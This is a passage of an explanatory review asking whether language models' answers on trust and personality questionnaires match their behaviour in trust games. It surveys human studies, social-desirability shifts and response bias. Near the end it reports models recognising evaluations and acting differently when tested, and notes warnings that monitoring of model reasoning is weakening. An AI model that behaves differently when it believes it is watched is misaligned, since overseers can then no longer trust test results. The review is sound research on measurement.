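# Do language models' self-reported trust and cooperation scores reflect stable dispositions?

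## Trust questions, trust games, and how well they agree in people

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Researchers have recently started giving these models the questionnaires that psychologists give to people, including ones about trust, agreeableness and cooperation. They have also had the models play the small money games that economists use to study the same qualities. The appeal is mostly practical. A questionnaire takes seconds to run, and if its scores showed how a model would behave in a negotiation or a shared task, developers could find this out early, without long and expensive trials. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this appeal but say the answers are useful only if they reliably predict behaviour.

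Suppose a model scores 4.6 out of 5 on a trust questionnaire. At least three accounts of that number are possible.

On the disposition account, the score reflects a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way that persists across occasions, wordings and situations. The model should then score about 4.6 again next week, and also when a researcher rephrases the questions. It should also risk more money on strangers than a model that scores 3.0.

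According to the social-approval account, the model has learned during training to answer as a pleasant, helpful assistant would, and pleasant people express trust in others. This habit could keep its scores very steady. But nearly every model trained this way would score near the socially approved end of the scale, the high scores would appear only after that training, and they would be only weakly related to the model's choices when no option looks nicer than another.

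On the prompt account, a model has no lasting score. It composes each answer from the text it is given, so rewording a question or reordering the options should change the result. Its self-report (answers about its own attitudes, traits or intentions) should match its behaviour only when both occur in the same conversation.

These accounts can be true together. A habit of giving approved answers is itself a disposition, but it concerns answering questions and may have no bearing on whom the model trusts with money, so a steady score is weak evidence of how the model would act in a trust game.

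The social-approval account depends on how developers build a model. They first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. This produces a base model, which continues any text in the manner of that text. Given a questionnaire, a base model may answer as any of the people whose writing it was trained on, or it may simply print more questions. All training after this stage is fine-tuning. Developers show the model example conversations in which an assistant responds well. Then they have people, or other models, compare pairs of responses, and they adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. This produces an instruct model, which follows instructions and responds as an assistant. Raters tend to prefer courteous, considerate replies, and this preference can affect the model's answers to a personality questionnaire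 even if no developer ever trained it on one. Kocielnik and colleagues list social desirability bias, a shift of answers towards what is socially approved, among the documented distortions in models' self-reports.

### The questions

The best-known trust question comes from the General Social Survey, a poll of American adults that began in 1972. Respondents choose between two statements, "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". Two companion questions are about whether most people would be fair or would take advantage if they could, and whether people mostly try to help or mostly look out for themselves. Researchers often add the three answers into an index. *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) reports that about 40 per cent of American respondents chose the trusting statement between 1972 and 1996, and explains why the answers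 are hard to interpret. Two people may answer differently because they expect different behaviour from the same group, picture different groups when they read "most people", or mean different things by trusting someone. Some may not answer honestly.

That question is about people in general, while a dyadic trust item is about one partner. For example, the respondent might rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with the statement "This partner would keep a promise to me even if it left them worse off." A person can score low on the general question and high on the dyadic item, since someone wary of strangers may trust a spouse completely.

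Personality questionnaires also measure trust. The Big Five, the most widely used scheme of personality traits, includes agreeableness, which covers trust, cooperativeness and concern for others. *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018) used the ten trust items from one personality questionnaire. Respondents rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One item is "I trust what people say". Another, "I suspect hidden motives in others", is reverse-keyed, so agreeing with it lowers the trust score.

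Reverse-keyed items guard against acquiescence, some respondents' tendency to agree with almost any statement. Suppose a respondent gives a 4 both to an item about trusting what people say and to a reverse-keyed item about suspecting hidden motives. The scorer subtracts the reverse-keyed answer from 6, which turns it into a 2, so the average is 3, the midpoint, and the tendency to agree cancels out. Social desirability bias does not cancel out, because a respondent who wants to look good gives the first item a 5 and the second a 1. After reverse scoring, both count as 5, just as they would for someone who really is that trusting. A questionnaire with balanced items can therefore reveal a model that agrees with everything, but it will still give the highest score to a model that has learned which answers people approve of.

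A researcher puts the statement and the scale into a prompt that tells the model to reply with a number only, and a script records the reply. Models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so researchers usually repeat the procedure. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model under 54 conditions, with three temperatures, several random seeds and several versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Other researchers record the probability that the model assigns to each option instead of sampling a reply. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next unless the researcher pastes the earlier exchange into the new prompt. Some studies do this, so the model can see its previous answers while it fills in the next item, and others don't.

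### The games

Economists distrust answers given with no money at stake, and prefer a behavioural measure, a score taken from choices in a game or task. The standard one for trust is the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. One player, the trustor, has some money and may send any part of it to another player, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the trustee then decides how much to give back.

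Suppose the trustor has 10 dollars and sends 6, which is tripled to 18. The trustee returns 9. The trustor ends with 13 dollars, the 4 she kept plus the 9 returned, and the trustee ends with 9. Together they have 22 dollars, up from 10. If the trustee had kept everything, the trustor would have ended with 4 and the trustee with 18.

In general, a trustor who starts with *E*, sends *x* and receives *y* back ends with *E* − *x* + *y*, and if the experimenter multiplies transfers by *m*, the trustee ends with *mx* − *y*. The trustor gains only if *y* is larger than *x*, which means the trustee must return more than 1/*m* of what arrived, or a third when the money triples. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, so a trustor who foresees this sends nothing, and the two finish with 10 and 0. In practice, trustors typically send about half of what they hold and trustees return a little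 over a third of what they receive, according to earlier research that McAuliffe and colleagues summarise. At those rates, trusting roughly breaks even.

Differences in the rules matter when comparing studies. *Trusting the Trust Game* (Banerjee, Galizzi and Hortala-Vallve, 2021) describes a version in which both players start with £10, so the trustee in the example above would end with 19. When the trustee starts with nothing, a trustor may send money simply to even out an unfair start, and giving both players the same sum removes that motive.

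The prisoner's dilemma has no first mover. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, and a common set of payoffs is this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 points each | Player 0, partner 5 |
| Player defects | Player 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does: 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 point, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. A game is called a social dilemma if each player gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. Experimenters often have the same pair play many rounds, which makes cooperation harder to interpret because a purely selfish player may cooperate in one round to secure the partner's cooperation in later ones.

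The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In the version used in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior* (Popov and Thielmann, 2024), four players each received €4 and decided how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally among all four, regardless of who had contributed. Each euro contributed returns 50 cents to every player, so the contributor loses 50 cents on it while the group as a whole gains a euro. Each player ends with €8 if all four give everything and €4 if nobody gives. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the fourth ends with €10 and the others with €6 each.

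None of these games isolates a single motive. A trustor who sends $6 may expect the trustee to repay her, which is trust in the strict sense, but she may also be altruistic and content to give the money away, or she may enjoy a gamble. Trustworthiness is a separate quality of the trustee, who knows what has arrived and runs no risk. Experimenters add other tasks to separate these motives. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say, so any gift reflects generosity or a sense of fairness, not an expectation of repayment. To measure attitudes to risk, Banerjee and colleagues had people pick one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain £8 to an even chance of £1 or £19.

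In their data the qualities overlap only partly. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the amount people sent correlated 0.40 with the amount they returned when they played trustee, 0.27 with their gifts in the dictator game and 0.46 with their contributions to a public good. Popov and Thielmann argue that different games allow different traits to affect behaviour. The trustor depends on a reply she cannot foresee, so her beliefs about other people should matter. The trustee is reacting to something another player has already done, so a tendency to repay good or bad treatment should matter more. Their data, from 2,479 people, supported part of this. Beliefs about others' good intentions predicted behaviour in both of the games where players depend on unknown choices (the trustor's side of the trust game and the public goods game). General concern for others' welfare predicted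 behaviour in only one of the two games where a player can exploit others, and the evidence on reciprocity was weak. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, also stress the difficulties and limits of using the trust game to measure how people differ in trust. Sending half its money in a trust game therefore does not by itself show that a model trusts.

### What a disposition would have to pass

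If a score reflects a disposition, it should stay much the same when researchers repeat the measurement, reword it, or change the situation. It should also predict behaviour measured separately.

A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when repeated. When researchers test this in people, they wait days or months between sessions, and the respondents' moods and circumstances vary in the meantime. The test is easy to run on a model and easy to pass, because at a low temperature an identical prompt produces nearly identical output. Passing shows that the answer is not random, but it doesn't distinguish between the three accounts, since a fixed prompt can produce a fixed answer under each of them.

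Rewording is a harder test, and it bears most directly on the prompt account. A researcher can paraphrase the statement, reverse its keying, or reorder the options. People don't answer reworded questions with perfect consistency either. Banerjee and colleagues asked the same respondents the General Social Survey trust question and a near-synonym about how much they trust most people, both on an 11-point scale, and the answers correlated at 0.58.

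A change of situation means a new partner, new stakes or a different game. A model that trusts in general should also trust outside the textbook trust game, whose rules and usual outcomes appear many times in its training text.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts behaviour measured separately, and it depends on the reliability of both measures. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6 and a game a reliability of 0.3, we can expect an observed correlation of at most √(0.6 × 0.3), or about 0.42, even if both measure the same quality. If the true correlation is 0.5, the expected figure falls to 0.21. A low correlation may therefore be due as much to an unreliable game as to a questionnaire that fails to measure trust.

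Calculating a correlation requires many pairs of scores. Researchers studying language models must also decide what supplies those pairs, a problem that hardly arises with people.

The nearest equivalent to human research is to give each model one questionnaire score and one game score, then correlate the two across models to see whether those that report more trust also act with more trust. Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models, which is a large set for the field, but with 11 points a correlation must reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. In human research, McAuliffe and colleagues estimate that a sample of 200 people gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20. Models are also not independent of one another. Several may come from one company and share most of their training, so ten models may provide only as much information as four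 or five independent ones.

Persona prompts, which instruct a model to answer or act as a described character, can provide enough data to calculate a correlation, because one model can play thirty characters and supply thirty pairs of scores. A model playing a warm-hearted nurse will probably both claim to trust people and send money, while the same model playing a suspicious pawnbroker will do neither, so the two scores will be highly correlated. That correlation measures how consistently the model carries out an instruction, and is weak evidence of how it behaves without an assigned character.

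The remaining method is to run one model many times under slightly different settings and correlate its scores across runs. This can mislead in the opposite direction. A model with a perfectly stable disposition might score 4.5 for trust and send 7 dollars on every run. The questionnaire would describe it well, but the correlation would be undefined because nothing varies. With a little random noise in both scores, the correlation would be near zero. A correlation near zero is therefore compatible with a strong disposition. A high correlation may come from the settings, since a friendlier system prompt can raise both the questionnaire score and the amount sent. The three methods can even give correlations with opposite signs for the same set of models.

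Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two sources of a correlation between self-report and behaviour. In common-cause coupling, some stable state of the model shapes both, which is close to what people mean by a disposition. In within-session context priming, the model's questionnaire answers are still in the conversation when the game begins, and the model acts in line with them. Both produce a positive correlation when the questionnaire and game share a conversation, but only common-cause coupling should produce one when they are in separate conversations.

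### How people score

The evidence does not support the assumption that people's answers to trust questionnaires agree well with how they play trust games. This matters when judging whether a poor match between the two in a language model shows that its answers reflect no stable disposition.

Glaeser and colleagues surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates, and three to four weeks later 196 of them played a trust game for real money. Players met their partners first. The trustor had $15 and chose how much to send to the trustee, and the experimenters doubled that amount. The average transfer was $12.41, and students who had said that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than those who had said one can't be too careful. The same survey questions did predict how students behaved as trustees, with an index of three questions correlating 0.34 with the money they returned. Asking students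 directly about their own trustworthiness didn't help, as the relationship was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The economists concluded that the best way to find out whether a person is trustworthy is to ask whether that person trusts others. One explanation they offer is that people judge strangers by themselves, so honest people tend to say that others are honest.

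Their finding about trustors is weaker than its fame suggests. Seventy-one per cent of the trustors sent the full $15, which left little variation for any questionnaire to predict. The margin of error on the 22-cent difference runs from about $1.80 less to $2.20 more, and the economists warn that they cannot rule out a small positive relation. Narrower questions predicted transfers better than broad ones. Students who rejected the statement that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who accepted it. An index of past conduct (lending money, lending possessions, leaving the door unlocked) correlated 0.22 with the amount sent. With a dozen attitude measures in the analysis, one or two might seem to predict transfers by chance, but the questions about strangers predicted transfers only between players who were strangers to each other, which chance would not readily explain.

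Two decades later, Banerjee and colleagues tested 1,052 people representative of the United Kingdom by age, gender and income, a sample better suited to finding small effects. Everyone played both roles online against an unknown partner. This time the General Social Survey question did correlate with behaviour, but only weakly, at 0.12 with the amount sent and 0.11 with the amount returned. After adjustment for altruism, cooperation, attitude to risk and personal background, each additional pound sent was associated with a score 0.08 points higher on the 11-point trust scale, so someone who sent all £10 would score less than one point above someone who sent nothing. The near-synonymous question about trusting most people correlated only 0.05 with the amount sent, which could be due to chance. Among 6,025 further respondents from six other countries, the link between transfers and the survey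 question held but was even smaller.

Answers to the trust question correlated more strongly with trustworthiness in the Harvard study and with trust in the British one. This disagreement is less sharp than it looks because both estimates are imprecise. With some 90 trustees, the Harvard correlation of 0.34 is compatible with true values from about 0.14 to 0.51, and the British figure of 0.11 has a margin of about 0.06. The British study also had trustees state in advance what they would return for every possible transfer, which the researchers suspect added error to their measure of trustworthiness. The Harvard ordering alone is not a safe basis for strong conclusions. The larger British sample deserves more weight in estimating the size of the link, which is small for both trust and trustworthiness.

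A single game may be too small a sample of behaviour. McAuliffe and colleagues tested this idea with 276 participants, mostly students, who played six rounds each as dictator, trustor and trustee. Individual games hardly matched the questionnaires meant to measure the same thing. Money sent correlated 0.10 with self-reported trust, money returned correlated 0.02 with self-reported trustworthiness, and gifts in the dictator game correlated 0.04 with self-reported altruism. None of these correlations was statistically significant. The games did correlate with one another, at about 0.5, so the researchers extracted a general cooperation factor, a statistical summary of what participants' decisions as trustee had in common with their decisions as dictator and trustor. This factor correlated 0.21 with self-reported trust, 0.20 with self-reported altruism, and 0.33 with trustworthiness as rated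 by friends and relatives. The last result matters because a participant's wish to look good to an experimenter cannot affect what a friend writes later.

At least a week later, 200 of the participants played again. The correlation between the general factor and self-reported trust fell from 0.21 to 0.00, even though participants' decisions in the two sessions correlated between 0.60 and 0.71. The psychologists favour one explanation, though they call it unproven: newcomers bring their everyday habit of protecting their reputation into the laboratory, but by the second visit they have learned that an anonymous game can't affect their reputation, so they stop playing to protect it. If so, a game can be reliable and still stop measuring the quality that the questionnaire describes. The result also shows that passing the repetition test doesn't guarantee passing the prediction test, in people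 or in machines.

Safra, Lettinga and colleagues (2022), in *Variability in repeated economic games*, used much more repetition. They recruited 275 people to play 16 trust games in each of ten sessions over three weeks, always as trustor, and to answer the three survey questions in the first and last sessions. About half dropped out, leaving 154 for the analysis. The questionnaire answers were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.62 between the two sessions. The game decisions were much less stable, with a reliability of 0.11, which means that stable differences between people accounted for only about a ninth of the variation in single choices. The researchers expected that averaging over all ten sessions would cancel the noise and show a stronger link with the questionnaire. However, the standardised slope, which can be read much like a correlation, rose only from 0.19 for the first session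 to 0.22 for all ten.

Simple arithmetic explains much of that small gain. If the errors in separate choices are independent and each choice has a reliability of 0.11, the average of 16 choices has a reliability of about 0.66, and the average of 160 reaches about 0.95. The observed correlation grows only with the square root of reliability, so the slope should rise by roughly a fifth, from 0.19 to 0.23. Most of the benefit of averaging came in the first session. For research on models, this means that a dozen or two varied decisions are far more useful than one, and that thousands add little.

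The design has a weakness as a test of trust, however. Participants knew that their partners were computer programs and saw the probability, between 65 and 80 per cent, that each would share, so choosing to play looks much like choosing to gamble. The figure of 0.11 is also for single choices, whereas the 0.60 to 0.71 that McAuliffe and colleagues found is for whole sets of rounds, so the two results do not contradict each other.

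The games also correlate weakly with behaviour outside the laboratory. Safra and colleagues cite a review by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez that found an average correlation of 0.14 between economic games and social behaviour in the field, and an experiment by the same pair that found a correlation close to zero. Results for agreeableness, the broader trait, are also mixed. *Shyness Weakens the Agreeableness-Prosociality Association via Social Self-Efficacy* cites studies in which agreeable people gave more to their partners across several games, and others that found no relation, or a negative one, between agreeableness and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

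Personality psychologists expect correlations this small. In people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20, as Kocielnik and colleagues note from a literature that goes back to Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968). Questionnaires about a person's intention to do one particular thing, the approach of the theory of planned behaviour, predict behaviour considerably better. McAuliffe and colleagues explain that broad traits correlate weakly with single choices because each choice has several causes: the broad trait, the peculiarities of the game, the traits that only such games bring out, and error. If a game score and a questionnaire score each have four independent causes that contribute equally, and share only one of them, the scores correlate at 0.25. On this reasoning, a correlation of 0.20 is fair evidence of a shared cause.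 It is also about the middle of the range of effects reported in research on individual differences.

A correlation of 0.10 or 0.20 between a language model's trust score and its play as trustor would be ordinary by human standards. It would also be ordinary for the score to predict what the model returns better than what it sends, or to stop correlating with play in a second session. All of these results have been found in people, and few psychologists would deny that people have lasting differences in trust. A weak correlation between questionnaire and game therefore cannot by itself show that a model lacks dispositions.

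## How models shift towards socially desirable answers on questionnaires

If a score reflects a disposition, it should not depend on how many questions a prompt contains. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They divided a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, into batches of 1 to 20 items and started a new conversation for each batch.

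Showing a model more questionnaire items at once gives it more evidence that somebody is assessing it, even though the items themselves stay the same. A single statement about trusting people could come from almost any text, but twenty statements about sympathy, tidiness, worry and parties look like a personality test.

GPT-4's scores on all five traits moved towards the socially approved end when each prompt contained twenty items instead of one. Its agreeableness rose from 3.64 to 4.41, while its neuroticism, which covers worry and vulnerability to stress, fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The 0.77-point rise in agreeableness equals 1.20 human standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread), enough to move a person from the middle of the population past about 88 per cent of it. The average shift across the five traits was also 1.20 standard deviations.

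The paper's summary gives this figure alongside 0.98 for Llama 3, but the two are not comparable because Llama 3's figure covers the step from one item to ten. Over that step, GPT-4 moved 1.06, Claude 3 Opus 0.62, GPT-3.5 0.48, Claude 3 Haiku 0.29 and Llama 2 0.18. Within each company, the newer or larger model moved more.

### What the checks rule out

Salecha and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise the questions as part of a personality survey. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 did so more than 90 per cent of the time, PaLM 2 55 per cent and GPT-3.5 45 per cent. Models that recognised the survey more often also tended to shift more towards socially desirable answers, though the association is rough with so few models.

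A more direct check was to tell GPT-4 in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five survey. Its scores then shifted even with a single item, by about as much as they did with five items and no announcement. In a larger batch, the model can also bring later ratings into line with earlier ones, but this can't explain the shift with a single item, which has no earlier ratings to match. The shift was still smaller than with twenty items, and consistency between ratings may explain part of that difference.

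Paraphrasing the items barely changed the size of the shift, so the model was not simply repeating answers it had memorised for the published wording. Shuffling the items also made little difference, so their original order did not cause the shift. The shift appeared at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, so random sampling does not explain it.

Salecha and colleagues used reverse-keyed items to check whether larger batches of questions merely made GPT-4 agree more. They prepared one version of the questionnaire with only positively keyed items and another with every item reversed, mostly by adding negations. Acquiescence alone would have moved the scores in opposite directions on the two versions, but they moved towards the socially desirable end on both, by an average of 0.76 points on the positive version and 0.37 on the reversed one. If larger batches increase both social desirability bias and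 acquiescence, and the two effects add together on the positive version and oppose each other on the reversed one, then the social desirability effect is the average of the two figures, about 0.57 points. This estimate is rough, since a model that misreads negations would also shift less on the reversed items.

The reliability scores did not reveal any of this. Internal consistency, which measures how closely answers to items on the same trait vary together, was above 0.8 for every trait, and 0.7 is usually considered adequate.

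### Agreeing with opposite statements

Acquiescence causes a different problem, which a two-item questionnaire is enough to show. Suppose the items are "I trust others" and the reverse-keyed "I distrust others", and five respondents answer them. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, provide formulas that split such answers into two parts. If *f* is the average answer to the positively keyed items and *r* the average answer to the reverse-keyed ones, then on a scale with midpoint 3:

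trait score = 3 + (*f* − *r*)/2

response bias = (*f* + *r*)/2 − 3

Response bias here means a pull towards one end of the scale whatever the item says.

| Respondent | "I trust others" | "I distrust others" | Trust score | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts people | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Wants to seem trusting | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Is neutral about trust | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
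| Disagrees with everything | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The last three respondents all score 3. That score describes the neutral respondent reasonably well, but for the other two it is an average of contradictory answers and doesn't describe either of them. The bias column identifies those two, but it doesn't detect social desirability.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models agree with opposite statements. For each respondent to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, they reverse-scored the reverse-keyed items and subtracted the average of those items from the average of the others. The difference averaged close to zero among about a million people who had taken the test online, but was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. By the formula above, the difference is twice the response bias, so Llama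 2's answers were about three-quarters of a point too high regardless of content. GPT-4's difference was larger than that of 89 per cent of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

Sühr and colleagues then tested whether the Big Five exist in models' answers. People's answers to agreeableness items rise and fall together, largely independently of their answers about, say, conscientiousness, and this grouping is why psychologists speak of five traits. Finding such groups requires respondents who differ, and the models varied too little by themselves, so the researchers had each model answer a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different characters. None of the three models produced the five clean groups, and only GPT-4 showed some tendency to treat opposite items as opposites. On a fit index where 1 is perfect and 0.95 acceptable, GPT-4's answers scored 0.78 for a simple version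 of the human pattern, against 0.79 for people. When the researchers allowed each trait three sub-traits, the fit for people improved to 0.90 and GPT-4's fell to 0.55. Yet GPT-4's internal consistency was 0.92, higher than the human 0.87, so high consistency means little when the assumed structure does not hold.

Because these answers came from persona prompts, they are weak evidence about a model with no assigned persona. The test of agreement with opposite statements used no personas, so it is better evidence about the models' default answers.

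The order and labels of the options can affect a model's answers more than the content of the questions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 multiple-choice questions from a United States census survey and recorded the probability of each option under different orderings. All the models favoured the option labelled "A". The preference was strongest in small models, and fine-tuning did not remove it. Averaged over the orderings, base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, while instruct models' answers varied more from question to question.

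An even spread of answers is unsurprising here, because the questions ask about matters such as health insurance and recent childbirth, and a language model has no such facts to report. Trust items, by contrast, have a socially desirable answer that a model could give. The preference for "A" applies more widely, because it would distort any questionnaire or game that always lists the trusting option first.

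### The same problems in newer models

All the models in those studies are now old. Meyer and colleagues repeated the test with opposite items on 56 instruct models. Ten of these were commercial systems queried in spring 2026, including three versions each of Claude and GPT-5.4. Meyer and colleagues gave each model a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and compared the results with those of 20,993 people.

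The test measures the correlation across respondents between agreement with positively keyed items and agreement with reverse-keyed ones. For agreeableness, the correlation was −0.69 in people, so those who agreed more with one kind of item tended to agree less with the other. Across models it was +0.61, so models that gave high numbers to one kind tended to give high numbers to the other. If ρ is this correlation, response bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents, which for agreeableness is about 16 per cent in people and 81 per cent in models. Over all five traits, the shares were 9 to 16 per cent in people and 81 to 90 per cent in models. Five models gave the same number to every item, but dropping them did not change the sign of any correlation. Leaving out reverse-keyed items with negations barely changed the result.

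The commercial models did better, with response bias on agreeableness that matched the median person's, although their bias on openness and extraversion was about double the human level. So for the strongest systems, the main objection to an agreeableness score is no longer that they agree with opposite statements.

Meyer and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning explains the bias, because some models lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, whereas acquiescence would push them all the same way. They add that social desirability would appear in the trait scores, not in the response bias, and that the trait scores varied little. But this low variation doesn't rule out social desirability, because their calculation divides up the differences between models, and an effect that raised every model's agreeableness equally would create no differences.

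The study's design may better explain why it found little sign of social desirability. For the main personality results, Meyer and colleagues showed each model one item at a time, and the models' scores clustered near the midpoint. GPT-4 had also scored nearest the midpoint in this condition. The two studies therefore agree where their conditions overlap, but Meyer and colleagues' main personality results do not show how far the newer models' averages would move if they saw more items at once.

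Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) found evidence that newer models favour socially approved answers. In *Personality Without Persons?*, they gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits behaved as one, with correlations of at least 0.92. A single preference for approved answers would produce this pattern, because it would raise or lower all the valued traits together. They also compared base with instruct models and found that fine-tuning moved scores in the approved direction.

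Findings on stability are mixed. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites work by Tosato and colleagues in which personality scores changed with paraphrase, item order and conversation history. This is compatible with the results of Salecha and colleagues, who showed only that the shift between small and large batches of questions survives paraphrasing. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality and found moderate reliability across variations of items and prompts.

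### Asking indirectly

Survey researchers reduce social desirability bias in people by hiding what a question is about. One method is the vignette, a short description of an imaginary person or situation, with several details that the researcher varies at random. For example, a respondent rating an application to rent a flat sees the applicant's occupation, hobby, family and gender, and may not notice that the study is about gender.

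In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave four sets of vignettes to eleven models and to roughly 500 people per set. In one set, respondents acted as landlords and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men. Four of the six instruct models rated trans women higher than men, by 0.05 to 0.15 points, and the other two rated them almost the same. But the same models' answers to ambiguous questions about social groups leaned towards stereotypes overall, and in free writing they produced more toxic text about African Americans than about European Americans.

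Weeber and colleagues suggest that a word such as "trans" is enough to bring out favourable ratings learned in fine-tuning, so the vignette does not conceal what is being measured. They did not test this mechanism directly, and it does not easily explain why the base version of Mistral 7B, which had not been fine-tuned, rated trans women 0.17 points higher. The three tasks also cover somewhat different groups and kinds of judgement. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that a method which lowers social desirability bias in people will do the same in models.

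Changing the wording has had limited success. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three models answer ten political and social questions as 5,441 imaginary Americans, each with a demographic profile, and compared the answers with those of real respondents. They then tested four changes to the prompts. Neutral third-person wording, which asked what "this respondent" would think, brought two of the three models closer to the human answers. Reversing the questions had mixed effects, and telling the model to reason analytically or to be sincere did not help systematically. Most improvements varied too much across the ten questions to support a general claim, but third-person wording by itself reliably reduced the lean towards approved answers in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini.

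These researchers could tell whether a change was an improvement because they had real people's answers to compare with. No such benchmark exists for a model's own trust. A third-person question is also not a self-report, since the model is predicting someone else's answer.

### Which score is the true one

The experiment does not establish that GPT-4's lower agreeableness score (3.64) is its honest answer and the higher one (4.41) a distortion, as the word "bias" suggests. With one item per prompt, GPT-4 scored between 2.87 and 3.64 on all five traits. Scores so near the midpoint could reflect honest answers, but they could also come from contradictory answers that cancel out, or from a model with too little context to answer as anyone in particular.

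The higher score could even be the more accurate one. Developers train assistants to be considerate, and one that is considerate towards its users would be right to report high agreeableness, even though that is also the socially desirable answer. Researchers can check a person's answers against ratings by friends, as McAuliffe and colleagues did. For a model, the equivalent is to measure its behaviour separately, and it is possible that neither score predicts that behaviour.

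The number of items in each prompt can also change how models rank against each other, because they do not all shift equally. Suppose one model scores 3.6 on agreeableness when given single items and 4.4 when given ten at once, while another scores 3.9 and 4.0. The second model scores higher than the first with single items but lower with batches.

The experiment establishes that GPT-4's score depends on context in a regular way. The shift persisted under paraphrasing, shuffling and changes of temperature, so it is a stable feature of how the model answers questionnaires. This is hard to reconcile with a version of the prompt account in which answers change haphazardly with wording. It fits the social-approval account well, with the qualification that the model favours socially approved answers more strongly when the prompt looks like a test.

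### Recognising a test, and what this means for games

Current models often say they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models in a safety test and in similar real programming work. In their written reasoning, the models identified an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. The test measured whether models respect warnings. Recognising it did not make them look better, as all six respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in real use.

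The models' beliefs about the test's purpose mattered more. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test concerned warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent when they thought they had to resist malicious instructions planted in their material. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample, but the result suggests a refinement of Salecha and colleagues' finding. The approved answers on a personality questionnaire are obvious, so recognising the test pushes scores in one direction. When a task's purpose is less obvious, recognition may push different models, or different runs of one model, in different directions.

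A model can notice a test without acting differently because of it, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the company gave little indication of the effect's size or direction. Anthropic also raises the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it measures, in a risk report described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Written reasoning is one of researchers' main sources of evidence, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several of the properties that make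 such monitoring possible are weakening.

Economic games have the same problem. In a trust game, the player is given ten dollars, any amount they send to a stranger is tripled, and the stranger decides how much to return. This setup is as easy to recognise as a personality questionnaire, and the money is usually imaginary, so a model gives up no more by choosing generously than by describing itself as generous. A model that treats the game as a test of cooperation may send most of its money, while one that treats it as a test of economic reasoning may send nothing. Either amount may differ from what the model would send in a real transaction.

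Games can also suffer from response bias. Meyer and colleagues included gambling tasks among their 29 measures and treated the label of the risky option like the keying of a questionnaire item. Models' choices looked consistent when the risky option always had the same label, but consistency fell to about zero or below when the label varied. In a prisoner's dilemma where "A" always means cooperate, a preference for "A" would likewise be counted as cooperation. Swapping the labels on half the trials would reveal this preference. It is harder to keep a model from recognising the game, because the rules that make a trust game a measure of trust also make it recognisable.

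## Questionnaire scores before and after fine-tuning, compared with behaviour

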